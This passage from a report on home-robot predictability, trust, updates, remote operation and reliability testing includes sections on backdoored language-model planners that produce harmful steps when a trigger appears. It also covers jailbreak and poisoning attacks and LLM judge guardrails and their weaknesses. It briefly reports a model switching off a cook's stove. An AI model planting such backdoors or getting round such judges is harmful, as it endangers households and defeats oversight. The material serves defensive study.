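From then on, whether the failures were alike or varied made no significant difference to trust. It affected perceived intelligence only after the second failure, when participants who had just seen a new kind of fault rated the robot as less intelligent, but this gap had disappeared by the third failure.

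In their abstract, Tabatabaei and colleagues report that repeated failures of one kind reduced trust and perceived intelligence less than varied failures did. That conclusion rests on one significant comparison out of four, with a p-value just below 0.05. Four independent comparisons would produce at least one such result by chance about 19% of the time.

The experiment doesn't show that consistency is useless, either. Three failures give people little chance to learn a pattern, and only six people saw each fault repeated. Even for them, the robot wasn't fully consistent, because it reacted differently each time it failed. The researchers also didn't ask anyone to predict the next failure, so it isn't clear that the people who saw the same fault repeatedly came to expect it.

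Whether the robot acknowledged its failure mattered much more. After grasping and planning failures, participants trusted the robot significantly more if it admitted that something was wrong. A vague apology raised trust about as much as a full explanation with a correction. After freezing failures, acknowledgement made no significant difference, perhaps because many participants interpreted the pause as thinking time.

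Participants' comments help explain why the robot's silence did harm. Some didn't know whether they should step in. After the robot misplaced a triangle, one participant thought they had misread the puzzle themselves. A robot that silently puts pills in the wrong compartment could have the same effect on someone who already doubts their memory. When the robot asked for help, some participants enjoyed the teamwork, while others took the request as a sign that the robot couldn't handle the task.

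Tabatabaei and colleagues also conclude that a severe failure reduces trust more when it follows a mild failure than when it follows another severe one. The severity of the previous failure did affect trust, but the statistical interaction needed to support this conclusion was not significant ($p=0.19$).

### What an apology can repair

An apology can restore some trust in a robot without improving its performance. Naderi and colleagues had 30 people work with a four-legged robot on two tasks modelled on construction work, fetching materials and counting bricks. After a failure, the robot showed a sad face, apologised and asked for a second chance. Participants regained 44% of their lost trust in the fetching task and 38% in the counting task. Most of the recovery was in their answers to questions about interaction and communication, and their ratings of the robot's competence recovered less.

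By Lee and See's standard, an apology is useful to the owner only if it helps her judge what the robot will do next. TIAGo's apology included "I didn't fully close my gripper", which helps because she can check whether the robot is holding the next cup properly. A sad face gives her no such information, and if it persuades her to let the robot carry fragile dishes, she trusts the robot more than she should.

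A robot's promise to improve gives people a definite expectation, so breaking it can reduce their trust further. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite an experiment by Nesset and colleagues in which a robot that promised to do better and then failed again lost more trust than one that had not responded to its failure at all.

### A known fault or a rare one

Mubin and Bartneck (2015), in *Do as I say*, provide some evidence that people cope well with a known fault. Their 23 participants used spoken commands to steer a small LEGO robot to four coloured markers, where it could shoot balls at a target. In reality, a researcher in another room pressed the buttons. Each participant had one of four kinds of robot:

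- a robot that obeyed every command
- a robot that always got one particular command wrong, for example by turning left when told to turn right
- a robot that made random mistakes on 30% of commands but corrected them at once
- a robot that made random mistakes on 30% of commands and didn't correct them

Participants with either of the predictable robots finished sooner, gave fewer commands and waited longer between them. They also spent longer on a tedious listening task supposedly meant to calibrate the robot's hearing, although this result was borderline ($p=0.05$). Mubin and Bartneck interpret the longer waits and listening as patience.

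Some participants with the consistently faulty robot stopped using the broken command. This is practical because a robot that can only turn left can still face right by turning left three times, but users can't work around a mistake that might follow any command.

However, some of the impatience could be due to the number of errors rather than their unpredictability. The unpredictable robots probably made more errors, since one of the two predictable robots made none and people could avoid most of the other's once they knew about them. Tabatabaei and colleagues kept the number of failures equal, so their experiment can't show how people would weigh a frequent fault they know about against a rarer one they can't foresee.

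Whether a family is better off with a dependable robot that does fewer jobs or an erratic one that does more probably depends on how much harm the failures do. Suppose one robot does 18 of 20 daily jobs dependably but can't open the dishwasher, so the family spends ten minutes a day doing the other two. Another robot can do all 20 but fails at a random 2% of them, or about once every two and a half days. If each failure takes ten minutes to clean up, the family spends an average of four minutes a day on them, so the erratic robot is better as long as it only makes a mess. But if four of its jobs involve hot food or medicine, and someone has to watch each of these for three minutes, the erratic robot takes up 16 minutes of the family's day, and the dependable one is easier to live with.

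An erratic robot may become familiar to people who spend time with it. Tabatabaei and colleagues describe research by Benford and colleagues with professional dancers, who at first found a robot unpredictable but came to trust it as they learned to anticipate its particular ways of moving. Dancers are unusually good at reading movement, however, and people can learn to anticipate a robot only if its movements follow a pattern.

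### When people trust a robot too much

People sometimes do what a robot asks even after watching it malfunction. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (2015), Salem and colleagues had a home robot make odd requests. According to Rossi and colleagues, participants followed its instructions no matter how erratically it had behaved. Robinette and colleagues simulated an emergency with artificial smoke, and everyone followed a robot towards the exit even though it had behaved erratically earlier.

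People may comply for reasons other than trust in the robot, so this may not contradict the finding that errors reduce trust. Rossi and colleagues point out that some participants in both experiments thought the situation was staged, or assumed they were meant to obey because they had agreed to take part. The experiments may therefore have measured trust in the researchers. A guest in a home might likewise obey a faulty robot, assuming that its requests come from the host.

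People seem to become more careful when they see a risk. *Investigating human perceptions of trust and social cues in robots* (Rossi, 2020) found that people "almost blindly trusted" a robot when an error would not have severe consequences. When the risk was higher, people who had interacted with a sociable robot did not trust its suggestions. This caution protects people only from risks they recognise, and many in the earlier survey thought a missed job interview was a bigger error than being given a dishwasher tablet instead of a painkiller.

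Overtrust can also develop in people who have never seen the robot fail. Suppose a robot carries a full pan across the kitchen every evening and spills it on average once in 500 trips. The chance that it completes its first 100 trips without a spill is $0.998^{100}\approx 0.82$, so about four families in five would see no spills for more than three months. These families would have little reason to keep standing by the pan and might let a toddler play nearby.

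A more reliable robot can therefore cause more accidents. If the robot fails on a share $p$ of its trips, and an attentive person prevents a share $c$ of the resulting accidents, the number of accidents per trip is

$$p(1-c)$$

when somebody is watching and $p$ when nobody is. Suppose people prevent 95% of accidents while they watch. A clumsy robot that spills once in 50 trips makes everyone careful, and causes one accident in 1,000 trips. The robot that spills once in 500 trips causes two in 1,000 once people stop watching. It is ten times as reliable and twice as dangerous. To be safer unwatched than the clumsy robot is watched, it would have to be more than $1/(1-c)=20$ times as reliable.

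Real people would probably catch fewer than 95% of accidents, which makes the reliable robot compare better. If they caught only half, the reliable robot would be five times safer.

Predictable movement probably makes people pay less attention to a robot. If it takes the same route at the same speed every evening, they have no reason to watch it, whereas a robot that wobbles keeps them alert. Making a robot wobble on purpose would be a bad remedy, because it would frighten people and might make the robot spill what it is carrying.

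It is better to help people anticipate when the robot may fail. A hundred successful trips across a dry floor are little evidence that it can cross a wet one safely, and the robot could point this out when it detects a puddle. Naderi and colleagues describe similar ways to prevent overtrust, such as disclosing a robot's limitations or how confident it is. With a boiling pan, it would be safer still for the robot to wait until the toddler is out of the kitchen, so that nobody's safety depends on an adult who has stopped watching.

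### Surprise and the appearance of a mind

A robot can be so predictable that its owner loses interest, for example if it tells the same joke every morning. Mubin and Bartneck cite research in which people found an unpredictable robot more engaging to compete against, and other work in which owners of Aibo, Sony's robot dog, enjoyed its unpredictability. They suggest that whether people want surprises depends on the robot's role. Participants in their own experiment were giving a robot orders and just wanted it to obey.

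Unpredictable behaviour may also make a robot seem more human. Adam Waytz and his colleagues have argued that people attribute minds to things partly to make sense of them, so they have more reason to attribute one to a machine that behaves erratically. For example, someone whose robot vacuum cleaner keeps returning to the same corner may say that it likes it there. *Effects of anticipated human-robot interaction and predictability of robot behavior* (2011), by Eyssel and colleagues, examined this question in robots. Mubin and Bartneck report that earlier research found unpredictable robots seemed more human, but they criticise it for using only a picture of a robot with a text. Their own participants, who interacted with a real robot, also tended to rate the unpredictable ones as more humanlike, but the study had only 23 participants and the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.07$).

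*Data underlying the article "I See What You Did There"* (Schadenberg, Reidsma and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes between being able to predict a robot's actions and judging the robot to be predictable. Suppose a robot turns its head whenever the cat comes in. Its owner can't predict the next turn because she doesn't know when the cat will come in. She may still call the robot predictable, since she can see what causes each turn. If the sofa hides the cat from her, the same movement looks random.

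Schadenberg and colleagues showed people videos of a robot's actions. Some viewers could see what caused the actions, while others couldn't because the researchers had hidden the cause or because there was none. Viewers who couldn't see a cause rated the robot as more unpredictable and less competent. The unpredictability ratings statistically accounted for part of the difference in competence ratings, though this doesn't prove that one judgement led to the other.

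The result means a robot can follow a regular rule and still look erratic to anyone who can't see what triggers it. Schadenberg and colleagues suggest that a robot should work out when a person may have missed the cause, and add something to make its reaction understandable. In the example, the robot could mention before turning that the cat is back. This is another reason to be cautious with questionnaires about predictability, because an owner who couldn't see the cat would give a low score to a robot that had done nothing irregular.

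### Varied talk and regular movement

One way to reconcile these findings is to let a robot vary what it says and how it expresses itself, while keeping its movements and safety behaviour regular. A companion robot could tell a new story every evening and still approach the armchair from the same side at the same speed. This fits Mubin and Bartneck's point about roles, because the same robot can be an entertainer when it talks and a servant when it carries a tray.

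However, the experiment with Pepper shows that varying what a robot says isn't always harmless. In the phase where Pepper made belittling remarks, researchers changed only its spoken feedback, but comfort, perceived safety, control and trust were all lower on average than in the phase with unpredictable movement. People probably reacted to the rudeness more than to the novelty. But a robot that composes its own remarks will sometimes say something hurtful, and developers can't check every sentence in advance.

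A robot's talk and movement are also hard to separate. When a humanoid gestures while telling a story, the person beside it needs to know how far its arms will reach. Gaze is expressive, but people also use it to guess where a robot is going. In the Robot House experiment where a robot lost its way, participants read intentions into head movements that only aimed a camera. If a robot glances around to seem lively, people may stop relying on its gaze even when it does show where the robot is going.

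Some of a robot's speech affects safety. When it hands over a cup, for example, "I'm letting go now" should sound the same every time, because people act on it. Varying the wording may be more charming, but a person with poor hearing might miss a new phrase and drop the cup. Behaviour that people rely on to decide what to do should therefore stay regular, whether it consists of words, glances or steps. The robot can vary behaviour that people merely enjoy, such as its jokes, provided it stands still while telling them.

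Varied talk poses a further risk, even when the talk itself is harmless. If it makes a robot seem to have a mind, people may assume the robot has other abilities that minds have, such as noticing that a child has crawled behind it. None of the experiments described here tested this, but it would be worth testing because a robot that tells stories fluently may have the same sensors as a silent one.

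### People with dementia and autistic children

The balance between surprise and regularity may differ for people with dementia and for autistic children. None of the experiments above set out to recruit either group, so the results may not apply to them.

Members of a household can normally learn a robot's habits and known faults, but someone with dementia may not remember meeting it yesterday and may have to make sense of it afresh each morning. The robot's behaviour therefore has to be understandable without prior experience of it, and a carer has to keep track of its faults on the person's behalf. The person may also need less variety, because a story they have forgotten will seem new when the robot repeats it. A change in the robot's voice or greeting could make a familiar machine in the bedroom seem like a stranger.

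Many autistic children find unexpected changes distressing, which is a reason to make a robot more predictable for them. The study by Schadenberg and colleagues came out of DE-ENIGMA, a European project on using robots to teach autistic children. In teaching, though, a child who practises greetings with a robot that always replies in the same words may be no better prepared for a classmate whose replies vary. A teacher could start with a fixed routine and then change one thing at a time, telling the child beforehand what will be different. The right pace depends on the child, so the adult who knows the child should control how predictable the robot is.

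## When the robot changes or someone else controls it

A teacher can tell an autistic child beforehand what will be different about a robot, but a household whose robot installs new software overnight may get no such warning. Its members may have learned which side of the sofa the robot approaches from and which jobs it gets wrong. That knowledge can stop being true when the manufacturer replaces the robot's control policy, or when a remote operator or an intruder takes over. These changes can be hard to notice because the robot looks the same.

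### Better on average, worse at a familiar job

All of a policy's skills depend on the same learned parameters, so teaching a robot to fold towels can change how it carries cups. Engineers call it catastrophic forgetting when a neural network loses an old skill while learning a new one.

A study of sabotage contains some useful figures on this. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025), in *MuTRAP*, trained language models to plan household chores. They made two versions of each model, one from clean data and one from data that included harmful examples, which were meant to take effect only when a request contained a secret trigger. They then gave both versions of five models ordinary requests without the trigger and ran the plans in a simulated home. These are the success rates for Llama-2-7B, which did best:

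| Chore | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Relax on sofa | 100% | 100% |
| Read book | 91% | 70% |
| Pet cat | 78% | 83% |
| Work on computer | 97% | 62% |
| Turn on light | 41% | 59% |
| Watch TV | 5% | 51% |
| Average | 69% | 71% |

A developer who looked only at the average would think the second version was slightly better, but a household that relied on the first version for the computer task would see that task's failure rate rise from about 3% to 38%. For the other four models, the average also rose while results on two of the six chores got worse.

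The researchers weren't studying updates, and their models are small and old. Some of the differences may come from chance, since two training runs on the same data rarely give identical results. A household could still see such differences after an update, because updating a learned policy usually involves a new training run.

An update can reduce a robot's failures and still cause more accidents. Suppose it cuts failures from 50 in 1,000 jobs to 30. If the new failures are unrelated to the old ones, 28 or 29 of the 30 will be on jobs that the old version would have done correctly. Suppose the family knew the old version's weak points and kept 80% of its failures from causing accidents, but can do so for only 20% of the new version's failures. Accidents then rise from 10 to 24 per 1,000 jobs. The family will eventually learn the new weak points, unless another update comes first.

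Jadhav and colleagues found that changing a robot's control policy can also make an old runtime monitor nearly useless, so the manufacturer should recalibrate the monitor before relying on its warnings.

### Notice, staged release and a way back

People who are notified of an update know when to stop relying on habit, although the notice doesn't make the robot any safer. The notice needs to describe the change in behavior, such as "The robot now picks up cups by the rim," rather than just promise "Performance improvements." The manufacturer can write such a description only after running the old and new versions on the same jobs and comparing what they did. Guests and small children won't read the notice, so the robot could also move more slowly near people for the first few days after an update.

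In a staged release, the manufacturer sends the update to a few homes first. If the update causes a serious accident in a share $r$ of homes each week, the chance of seeing at least one in a week's trial in $n$ homes is

$$1-(1-r)^n$$

With $r$ at one in 1,000, a trial in 100 homes has about a 10% chance of revealing the problem. A 95% chance requires about 3,000 homes, which is nearly a third of NEO's first 10,000 orders. Staged release therefore catches common faults well but often misses rare ones. Volunteers without small children are the safest people to start with, but a trial in their homes can't show how the new version behaves around a toddler.

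Undoing a software update would restore the behaviour that the household knows. It could also reopen security holes that the update had closed, so manufacturers should release security fixes separately from changes in behaviour. A family could then refuse a new way of carrying cups, for example, and still install the security fixes.

### Remote operators

1X sells remote operation as part of NEO. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* reported that NEO could do only the most basic tasks alone, such as opening a door, and probably couldn't handle anything longer than 30 seconds, though 1X may have improved it since. For other chores, the owner schedules a session in which an employee at 1X's California headquarters controls the robot, seeing and hearing through its cameras and microphones.

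Owners can set some limits on an operator's control. Unpublished's *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal and PC Magazine, reports that an operator can't take control of NEO without the owner's approval and can't send it into rooms the owner has put off limits. 1X can blur people in the operator's view, and NEO's "ear-rings" change colour while an operator is active.

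The sessions also give 1X training data. "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better," chief executive Bernt Børnich told the Journal. TechRadar's *Neo robot sounds like the answer to our home chore prayers* quotes an assurance that 1X doesn't sell the data or build profiles from it, and that owners can opt out of helping to improve NEO. It also reports a Reddit user's fear that police with a warrant could make an operator search an empty house. This is speculation, but requiring an owner's approval protects the home only as long as 1X enforces that requirement.

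Visitors haven't approved the remote-control session, and they won't understand a coloured ring unless they know what the colours mean. The Robot Report published an argument that 1X should openly present NEO as a way for people to work remotely, which would require disclosing when someone is controlling it. A spoken announcement at the start of each session would reach more people than a light, including anyone who isn't looking at the robot.

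An operator can make a robot easier or harder to predict. A person is probably better than the robot's software at recognizing why a child is running towards the dog. But operators may move the robot differently from the software and from each other, so what residents have learned about its movements may not apply while an operator is in control.

Operators also react more slowly than software. Suppose the video and commands together take 0.2 seconds to travel, and the operator takes another 0.7 seconds to respond. A robot moving at 0.8 metres per second and braking at 2 metres per second squared then needs 0.88 metres to stop. If its own software reacts in 0.2 seconds, it needs only 0.32 metres. The robot's safety filter should therefore stay active during remote sessions. Blurring the video may make the operator's job harder if it hides where a child is looking. Human control doesn't guarantee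 safety either. The museum in Xiangyang blamed the operator for its robot's kick.

### How operators distort a robot's record

An owner who doesn't know which chores an operator controlled may credit the robot with the operator's skill. Suppose that operators control a robot for 70 of its first 100 chores and succeed at 98% of them, while the robot does the other 30 alone and succeeds at 70%. The combined success rate is about 90%. An owner who knows only this figure will expect the robot to fail at about one chore in ten when it works alone, but she should expect it to fail at three in ten.

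The mistake is worse if operators do the difficult chores. A family that has watched NEO load the dishwasher perfectly for two months may have been watching a skilled operator's work the whole time. If 1X uses those sessions to train the robot's policy, NEO may later load the dishwasher on its own. The family will see the same robot doing the same job and have no reason to supervise it more closely, even though the policy is less experienced than the operator was.

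A simple remedy is to keep separate records for the robot and its operators, and to tell the household when a chore passes from one to the other. Owners may also want this because people's sense of agency can depend on who drives the robot. In the study by Yang and colleagues, it was weakest when the driver was a hired professional.

### When strangers take over

Intruders took control of Ecovacs robot vacuums in several American cities in 2024 and shouted abuse through their speakers, as the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that year. A hijacked robot with arms or legs could do more harm than a vacuum, which can do little to people beyond filming and frightening them.

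IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* describes a wireless security flaw in two robot dogs and two humanoids from Unitree. The flaw gave attackers complete control, and an infected robot could infect others within radio range. To Spectrum's knowledge, this was the first major public exploit of a commercial humanoid. Some of the security lapses behind it were still present in September 2025. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* reports that Chinese developers later showed similar takeovers of humanoids and four-legged robots at GEEKCon, a hacking event in Shanghai.

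Ordinary failures are spread out over time. If each of 10,000 robots has a one-in-1,000 chance of a serious failure on a given day, about ten homes are affected that day. A single security flaw could let one person take control of all 10,000 on the same day. Nobody can estimate this risk from a manufacturer's accident record, because the first takeover recorded may involve thousands of robots.

### Sabotage that stays hidden

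Someone can also sabotage a robot's software before the robot reaches the home. In a backdoor attack, the sabotaged model works normally until its input contains a trigger the attacker has chosen. Al Nahian and colleagues built such backdoors into planners based on seven language models. The planners produced harmful steps at least 97% of the time when a trigger was present and behaved safely at least 99% of the time when it was not.

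The researchers, whose paper was due to appear at the robotics conference IROS in 2026, also ran a sabotaged planner on a real robot with a single arm on a wheeled base. When a request to serve an apple contained a trigger, the robot put the apple on a cutting board, picked up a toy knife and went on to the last step of its plan, cutting a toy hand.

The attacker needs an opportunity to corrupt the planner's training, which a passing stranger doesn't have. The experiment shows that the sabotage is possible but doesn't measure how often anyone attempts it. The opportunity may be common, though. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that developers usually train vision-language-action models on demonstrations from many sources, some of which nobody may have vetted.

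People learn to trust a machine mainly by watching it work, and a backdoor undermines this. Each successful trip across the kitchen is a little evidence that a robot rarely spills through ordinary faults. But it is almost no evidence against a backdoor, because a sabotaged robot acts like a sound one until the trigger appears. If one robot in 1,000 is sabotaged, the chance that a particular robot is sabotaged is still about one in 1,000 after a year of faultless work. Developers therefore have to look for backdoors directly. Al Nahian and colleagues planted up to 20 triggers in one planner and expect this to weaken methods that look for a single trigger, but they left tests of defences to later work.

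### Other attacks, and what defences achieve

Li and colleagues divide attacks on vision-language-action models into those that corrupt training and those that interfere with a robot in use.

| Attack | Likely effect in a home |
|---|---|
| Poisoned training data or a backdoor | The robot seems normal until a trigger appears |
| Misleading images or objects in the camera's view | The robot misjudges what it sees and moves wrongly |
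| Wording that gets round the model's refusals (a jailbreak) | The robot obeys a request it should refuse |
| A freezing attack | The robot stops acting |

Even the last of these can hurt someone if it hits a humanoid in mid-stride.

Some defences change how the model is trained, for example by adding safety constraints or making it unlearn dangerous behaviour. Others work while the robot is in use, such as runtime monitors, physical fail-safes and guardrails that check the robot's decisions. Li and colleagues warn that a check that takes too long can make even a correct decision useless.

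Altaweel, Al Nahian and colleagues (2026), in *PROTEA*, tested a guardrail in which a second language model judges a plan before the robot carries it out. They inserted 91 harmful behaviours, such as starting fires, contaminating drinks and throwing away keys, into household plans in a simulator. In the harder cases, several harmless steps separated the harmful ones, so that no single step looked very suspicious.

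When the judge read the whole plan at once, the share of harmful plans it caught depended greatly on the model. Grok-3-mini caught 96% and GPT-4o-mini 94%, but Mixtral-8x22B caught only 53% and Phi-4 51%. For all six models tested, at least 90% of the plans each model flagged were harmful. Throwing away valuables was the hardest harm to detect, perhaps because throwing things away is also a normal chore.

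The researchers' own method, PROTEA, removes irrelevant objects from the description of the room and has the judge examine one action at a time while keeping track of what has changed. This helped the weaker models considerably but made the three best ones worse, because they began to treat harmless actions, such as walking towards a bin, as threats. With Grok-3-mini, the share of alarms that were real fell from 93% to 69%, and the share of harmful plans caught didn't improve.

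As with runtime monitors, a larger share of the alarms would be false in a home than in the test, because almost every plan in a home is harmless. If half the plans in the test were harmful, Grok-3-mini's figures imply false alarms on about 7% of harmless plans when it judged each plan as a whole and 43% when it judged step by step. For a robot with 20 jobs a day, that is one or two false alarms daily in the first case and eight or nine in the second. The judge must also be trustworthy, and it can't stop an intruder who bypasses the planner and commands the motors directly.

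Physical limits are more dependable here because a light, padded arm stays light and padded whoever controls it. Limits on speed and force also help, provided they run on a separate computer that neither an operator nor a software update can override. A switch that disconnects the robot from the network would block remote intruders, but it would also block operators and security fixes, and it wouldn't stop a backdoor already in the software.

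### The American restriction on foreign robots

On July 28, 2026, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which must approve most electronic devices before they can be sold in the country, added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to its list of equipment that threatens national security. New models generally can't get approval unless the Department of War exempts them. The FCC (2026) was acting on a decision by national security agencies. The agencies said that dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy and national security, and that hostile actors could use networked robots to watch Americans or could take control of the robots remotely.

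The restriction applies to makers of any nationality, but Axios' *Trump administration bans Chinese hardware with eye on AI race* (2026) predicted that it would affect China most. According to Tom's Hardware, it covers not just humanoids but any ground robot that weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms) with its dock, senses its surroundings and has a fairly ordinary network connection, including many robot vacuums. Schock (2026) reports in *US-Saugroboter-Bann* that 13 robot makers had exemptions by the end of October, and only one of them, the American start-up Matic, made vacuum cleaners. Applicants must submit a plan for moving production to the United States. Since moving a factory doesn't fix a flaw in the software, this requirement gives some support to the critics mentioned in IMPO's *Security Risks Used to Reinforce Foreign Robotics Block*, who think the measure has more to do with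 protecting the market than with security.

The takeovers in Shanghai and the flaw in Unitree's robots suggest that the cybersecurity risk is real. But the restriction does little to protect homes that already have a robot, because owners can keep using it. Shops can also keep selling models that the FCC approved earlier, including any with known flaws. The restriction exempts medical devices, including powered wheelchairs, according to the law firm Pillsbury, even though a person in a hijacked wheelchair would find it especially hard to get away.

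The measure also doesn't set a security standard for robots made in the United States. 1X builds NEO in California, so the restriction probably doesn't cover it. The rules don't require any manufacturer to announce a change in a robot's behaviour, provide a way to return to an older version or tell guests that an operator is watching. A backdoor in a planner's training data would work equally well wherever the robot was built.

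Under the FCC's normal rules, listing foreign robots would also have blocked changes to models the agency had already approved. The FCC's *Office of Engineering and Technology Announces Waiver of Prohibitions* (2026) lets these robots keep receiving updates until at least January 1, 2029, if the updates protect consumers or keep the devices working. It isn't clear whether an update that teaches a robot a new chore would qualify. Consumer Reports warns that owners might stop receiving updates after that date. A robot whose software never changes would be easier for its household to predict, but any security hole that someone found would stay open for as long as the robot was connected.

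## Showing that a robot can be counted on

An update that changes how a robot behaves makes its past record less informative. A family may have seen the old version carry soup for a year without a spill, but they have not yet seen the new version carry any. The manufacturer therefore needs new evidence that people can rely on each version before releasing it. The most obvious way to get this evidence is to run the robot many times and count the failures.

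### What a clean record proves

Suppose a robot fails at a share $p$ of its jobs, and each job is independent of the others. The chance that it gets through $n$ jobs without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. If that chance is below 5%, a clean record would have taken unusual luck, so testers can reject that value of $p$ with 95% confidence. Solving $(1-p)^n=0.05$ gives

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. A robot with 300 clean trials has therefore shown only that it fails less than 1% of the time. At 20 jobs a day, a 1% failure rate would still mean a failure every five days.

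Showing that a robot's failure rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. One robot doing 20 jobs a day would need just over four years, and 100 robots working at the same pace would need 15 days. If one trial fails, the number needed rises to about 47,000.

### Why one home can't stand for the rest

Testing 100 robots in 100 homes provides better evidence than testing one robot in one home for four years, even if the total number of jobs is the same. Trials in one home share a floor, a set of cups and a family, so they aren't independent. Suppose a robot can't detect glass doors, and one home in 20 has a glass door. A test in a single home has a 95% chance of missing the problem, however long it lasts. Testers would need about 60 homes for a 95% chance of including one with a glass door.

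Statisticians have a rough formula for how many independent trials such a test is worth:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{Hm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

Here $H$ is the number of homes, $m$ is the number of trials in each, and $\rho$ is the correlation between trials in the same home. $\rho$ is 0 if the home makes no difference and 1 if every trial in a home has the same result. The table shows how much evidence 10,000 clean trials provide if $\rho$ is 0.1, a value chosen for illustration.

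| Homes | Trials in each | Equivalent independent trials | Failure rate shown to be below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10 | 26% |
| 10 | 1,000 | 99 | 3% |
| 100 | 100 | 917 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 5,263 | 0.06% |

Robots behave differently from home to home. In the HomeLoop simulations, the model Gemma did not interfere with the cook either time in the original house, but it switched off the stove in seven of eight other houses.

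### How long a robot works without help

Success rates also depend on how each trial starts. Researchers usually reset the scene before every attempt, but a home robot has to start with things wherever its last job left them. *Habilis-β* (2026), from the company Tommoro Robotics, describes a test that removes most of the resets. The robot repeats a task for a fixed time, typically an hour, and people step in only when it can't continue. Tommoro records an intervention whenever the robot exceeds the time limit for a task or an operator has to stop it.

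The test yields two measures, tasks completed per hour and the mean time between interventions:

$$\text{TPH}=\frac{N_{\text{succ}}}{T/3600},\qquad \text{MTBI}=\frac{T}{K}$$

where $T$ is the length of the run in seconds, $N_{\text{succ}}$ the number of completed tasks and $K$ the number of interventions. Tommoro compared its own vision-language-action model, Habilis-β, with π0.5 on a humanoid doing logistics work.

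| | Habilis-β | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 82.7% | 19.6% |
| Tasks completed per hour | 124 | 19 |
| Mean time between interventions | 137 s | 46 s |
| Interventions per hour | 26 | 78 |

Habilis-β did far better, but a home robot that needed help as often would interrupt someone about four times during a ten-minute chore. A success rate of 83% doesn't make this obvious. Tommoro's engineers also found in early experiments that models trained in the usual way could do well in single trials but get rapidly worse when they repeated the task.

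For a household, the number of interventions per completed task is probably a more useful measure than the time between interventions, which can be misleading when robots work at different speeds. In simulation, Habilis-β averaged 39 seconds between interventions and π0.5 averaged 31, but Habilis-β completed nearly five times as many tasks. It needed help about once for every six tasks it completed, while π0.5 needed it about once per task.

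An hour is also too short to prove much. If the rate of interventions is constant, an hour without any shows only that they happen less than three times an hour, or more than 20 minutes apart on average. By the same reasoning, the two hours that π\*0.6 spent folding laundry without interruption show that its interventions are at least 40 minutes apart on average. A manufacturer that wants to advertise less than one intervention a week needs three weeks without any, preferably in many homes.

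When manufacturers measure how often a robot needs help, they should include rescues by remote operators. Otherwise, they could improve the figure just by hiring more operators. The measure also misses damage that doesn't stop the work, such as when a robot scratches a table and carries on.

### When nobody is there to help

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) reviews robots and sensors that support older people. It reports that field studies consistently find that everyday details such as clutter, noise and changing light affect how people use robots, often in ways that differ from what laboratory work suggested.

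Their comparison of care homes and private homes shows why success in one is weak evidence of success in the other. Care homes have similar rooms and staff who can reset a robot, but their corridors are full of walkers, hoists and oxygen stands. Private homes vary much more. They have no staff, visits from carers are often far apart, and there may be nobody comfortable with technology.

Suppose a robot gets stuck about a day after each restart. In a care home, a nurse frees it in two minutes. A man who lives alone may have to wait for his daughter, who visits every three days, so his robot works only one day in three. Yet it needs one intervention every three days, compared with one a day in the care home. Anyone who counted interventions per week would conclude that the robot works better in the man's home.

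Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend measuring how long a robot takes to recover from a fault, along with false alarms per day, staff workload and long-term reliability. They want recovery to require no technical skill and basic functions to keep working when the network fails. They also warn that staff may disable a capable system if its alerts are unpredictable or add to their work. An afternoon's trial can't reveal this problem, because people will put up with a nuisance for that long.

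### Worst events and surprises

Different measures can favour different robots. Imagine that two robots have each done 1,000 jobs.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs done correctly | 980 | 950 |
| Interventions | 12 | 40 |
| Failures that residents saw coming | 2 of 20 | 40 of 50 |
| Failures that surprised them | 18 | 10 |
| Worst event | Hot soup on a guest | Broken plate |

Robot A succeeds more often and needs less help, but Robot B surprises its household less often and has hurt nobody. Most families with small children should probably prefer B, though they could not tell this without the bottom three rows of the table.

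The worst event in 1,000 jobs depends partly on luck, so it is a poor estimate of what a robot might do in the next 1,000. Testers can learn more by staging dangerous moments. If a child steps into the robot's path once in 100 jobs, then 30,000 ordinary jobs contain about 300 such encounters, which testers could stage with a child-sized dummy. If the robot never hits the dummy, they have shown that it would hit a child in fewer than 1% of encounters, and so in fewer than one job in 10,000. Staging the encounters saves a lot of time, but the result relies on the estimate of one encounter in 100 jobs. It also relies on the dummy behaving like a child, and a dummy sliding along a rail can't turn back for a dropped toy as a child might.

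If testers pause the robot to ask people what it will do next, they should report the share of failures that people foresaw as well as the share of correct answers. Someone who always predicts success would be right 98% of the time about robot A but foresee none of its failures. Testers should repeat the test after each major update.

Other kinds of evidence can reduce the number of trials needed. Measurements of contact force apply to any job the robot does, formal verification can cover every run of a simplified model, and a runtime monitor may catch some failures that testing missed.

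### ISO 13482

ISO 13482, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the main international safety standard for robots that help people at home. Compliance is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. The current edition, *Robots and robotic devices — Safety requirements for personal care robots* (2014), covers mobile servant robots, physical assistant robots and robots that carry people. *A guide to the British Standard for personal care robots*, from Britain's national standards body, BSI, gives examples of household tasks, including fetching drinks, picking things up from the floor and opening curtains.

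A manufacturer has to identify a robot's hazards and reduce the risks to an acceptable level through safe design, protective measures and information for users. Two of the hazards listed in *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) relate to predictability. The robot may make a wrong autonomous decision, and people may be unaware of the robot. A manufacturer can make wrong decisions rarer or limit the harm they do. For example, if a robot might confuse a dishwasher tablet with a painkiller, its manufacturer could improve its object recognition or prevent it from handling medicine at all.

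The 2014 edition was less definite about collisions. ISO acknowledged that no exhaustive, internationally recognised data on pain or injury limits existed at the time. A 2020 technical report, listed in *Trust and Safety* (2021), provides safety-related test methods for the standard, but technical reports offer guidance rather than requirements.

ISO has been revising the standard because manufacturers had little real-world experience with service robots in 2014. BSI's *ISO/PWI 13482* explains that the first edition didn't distinguish enough between types of robot, and that some of its requirements didn't reflect which parts were on the market.

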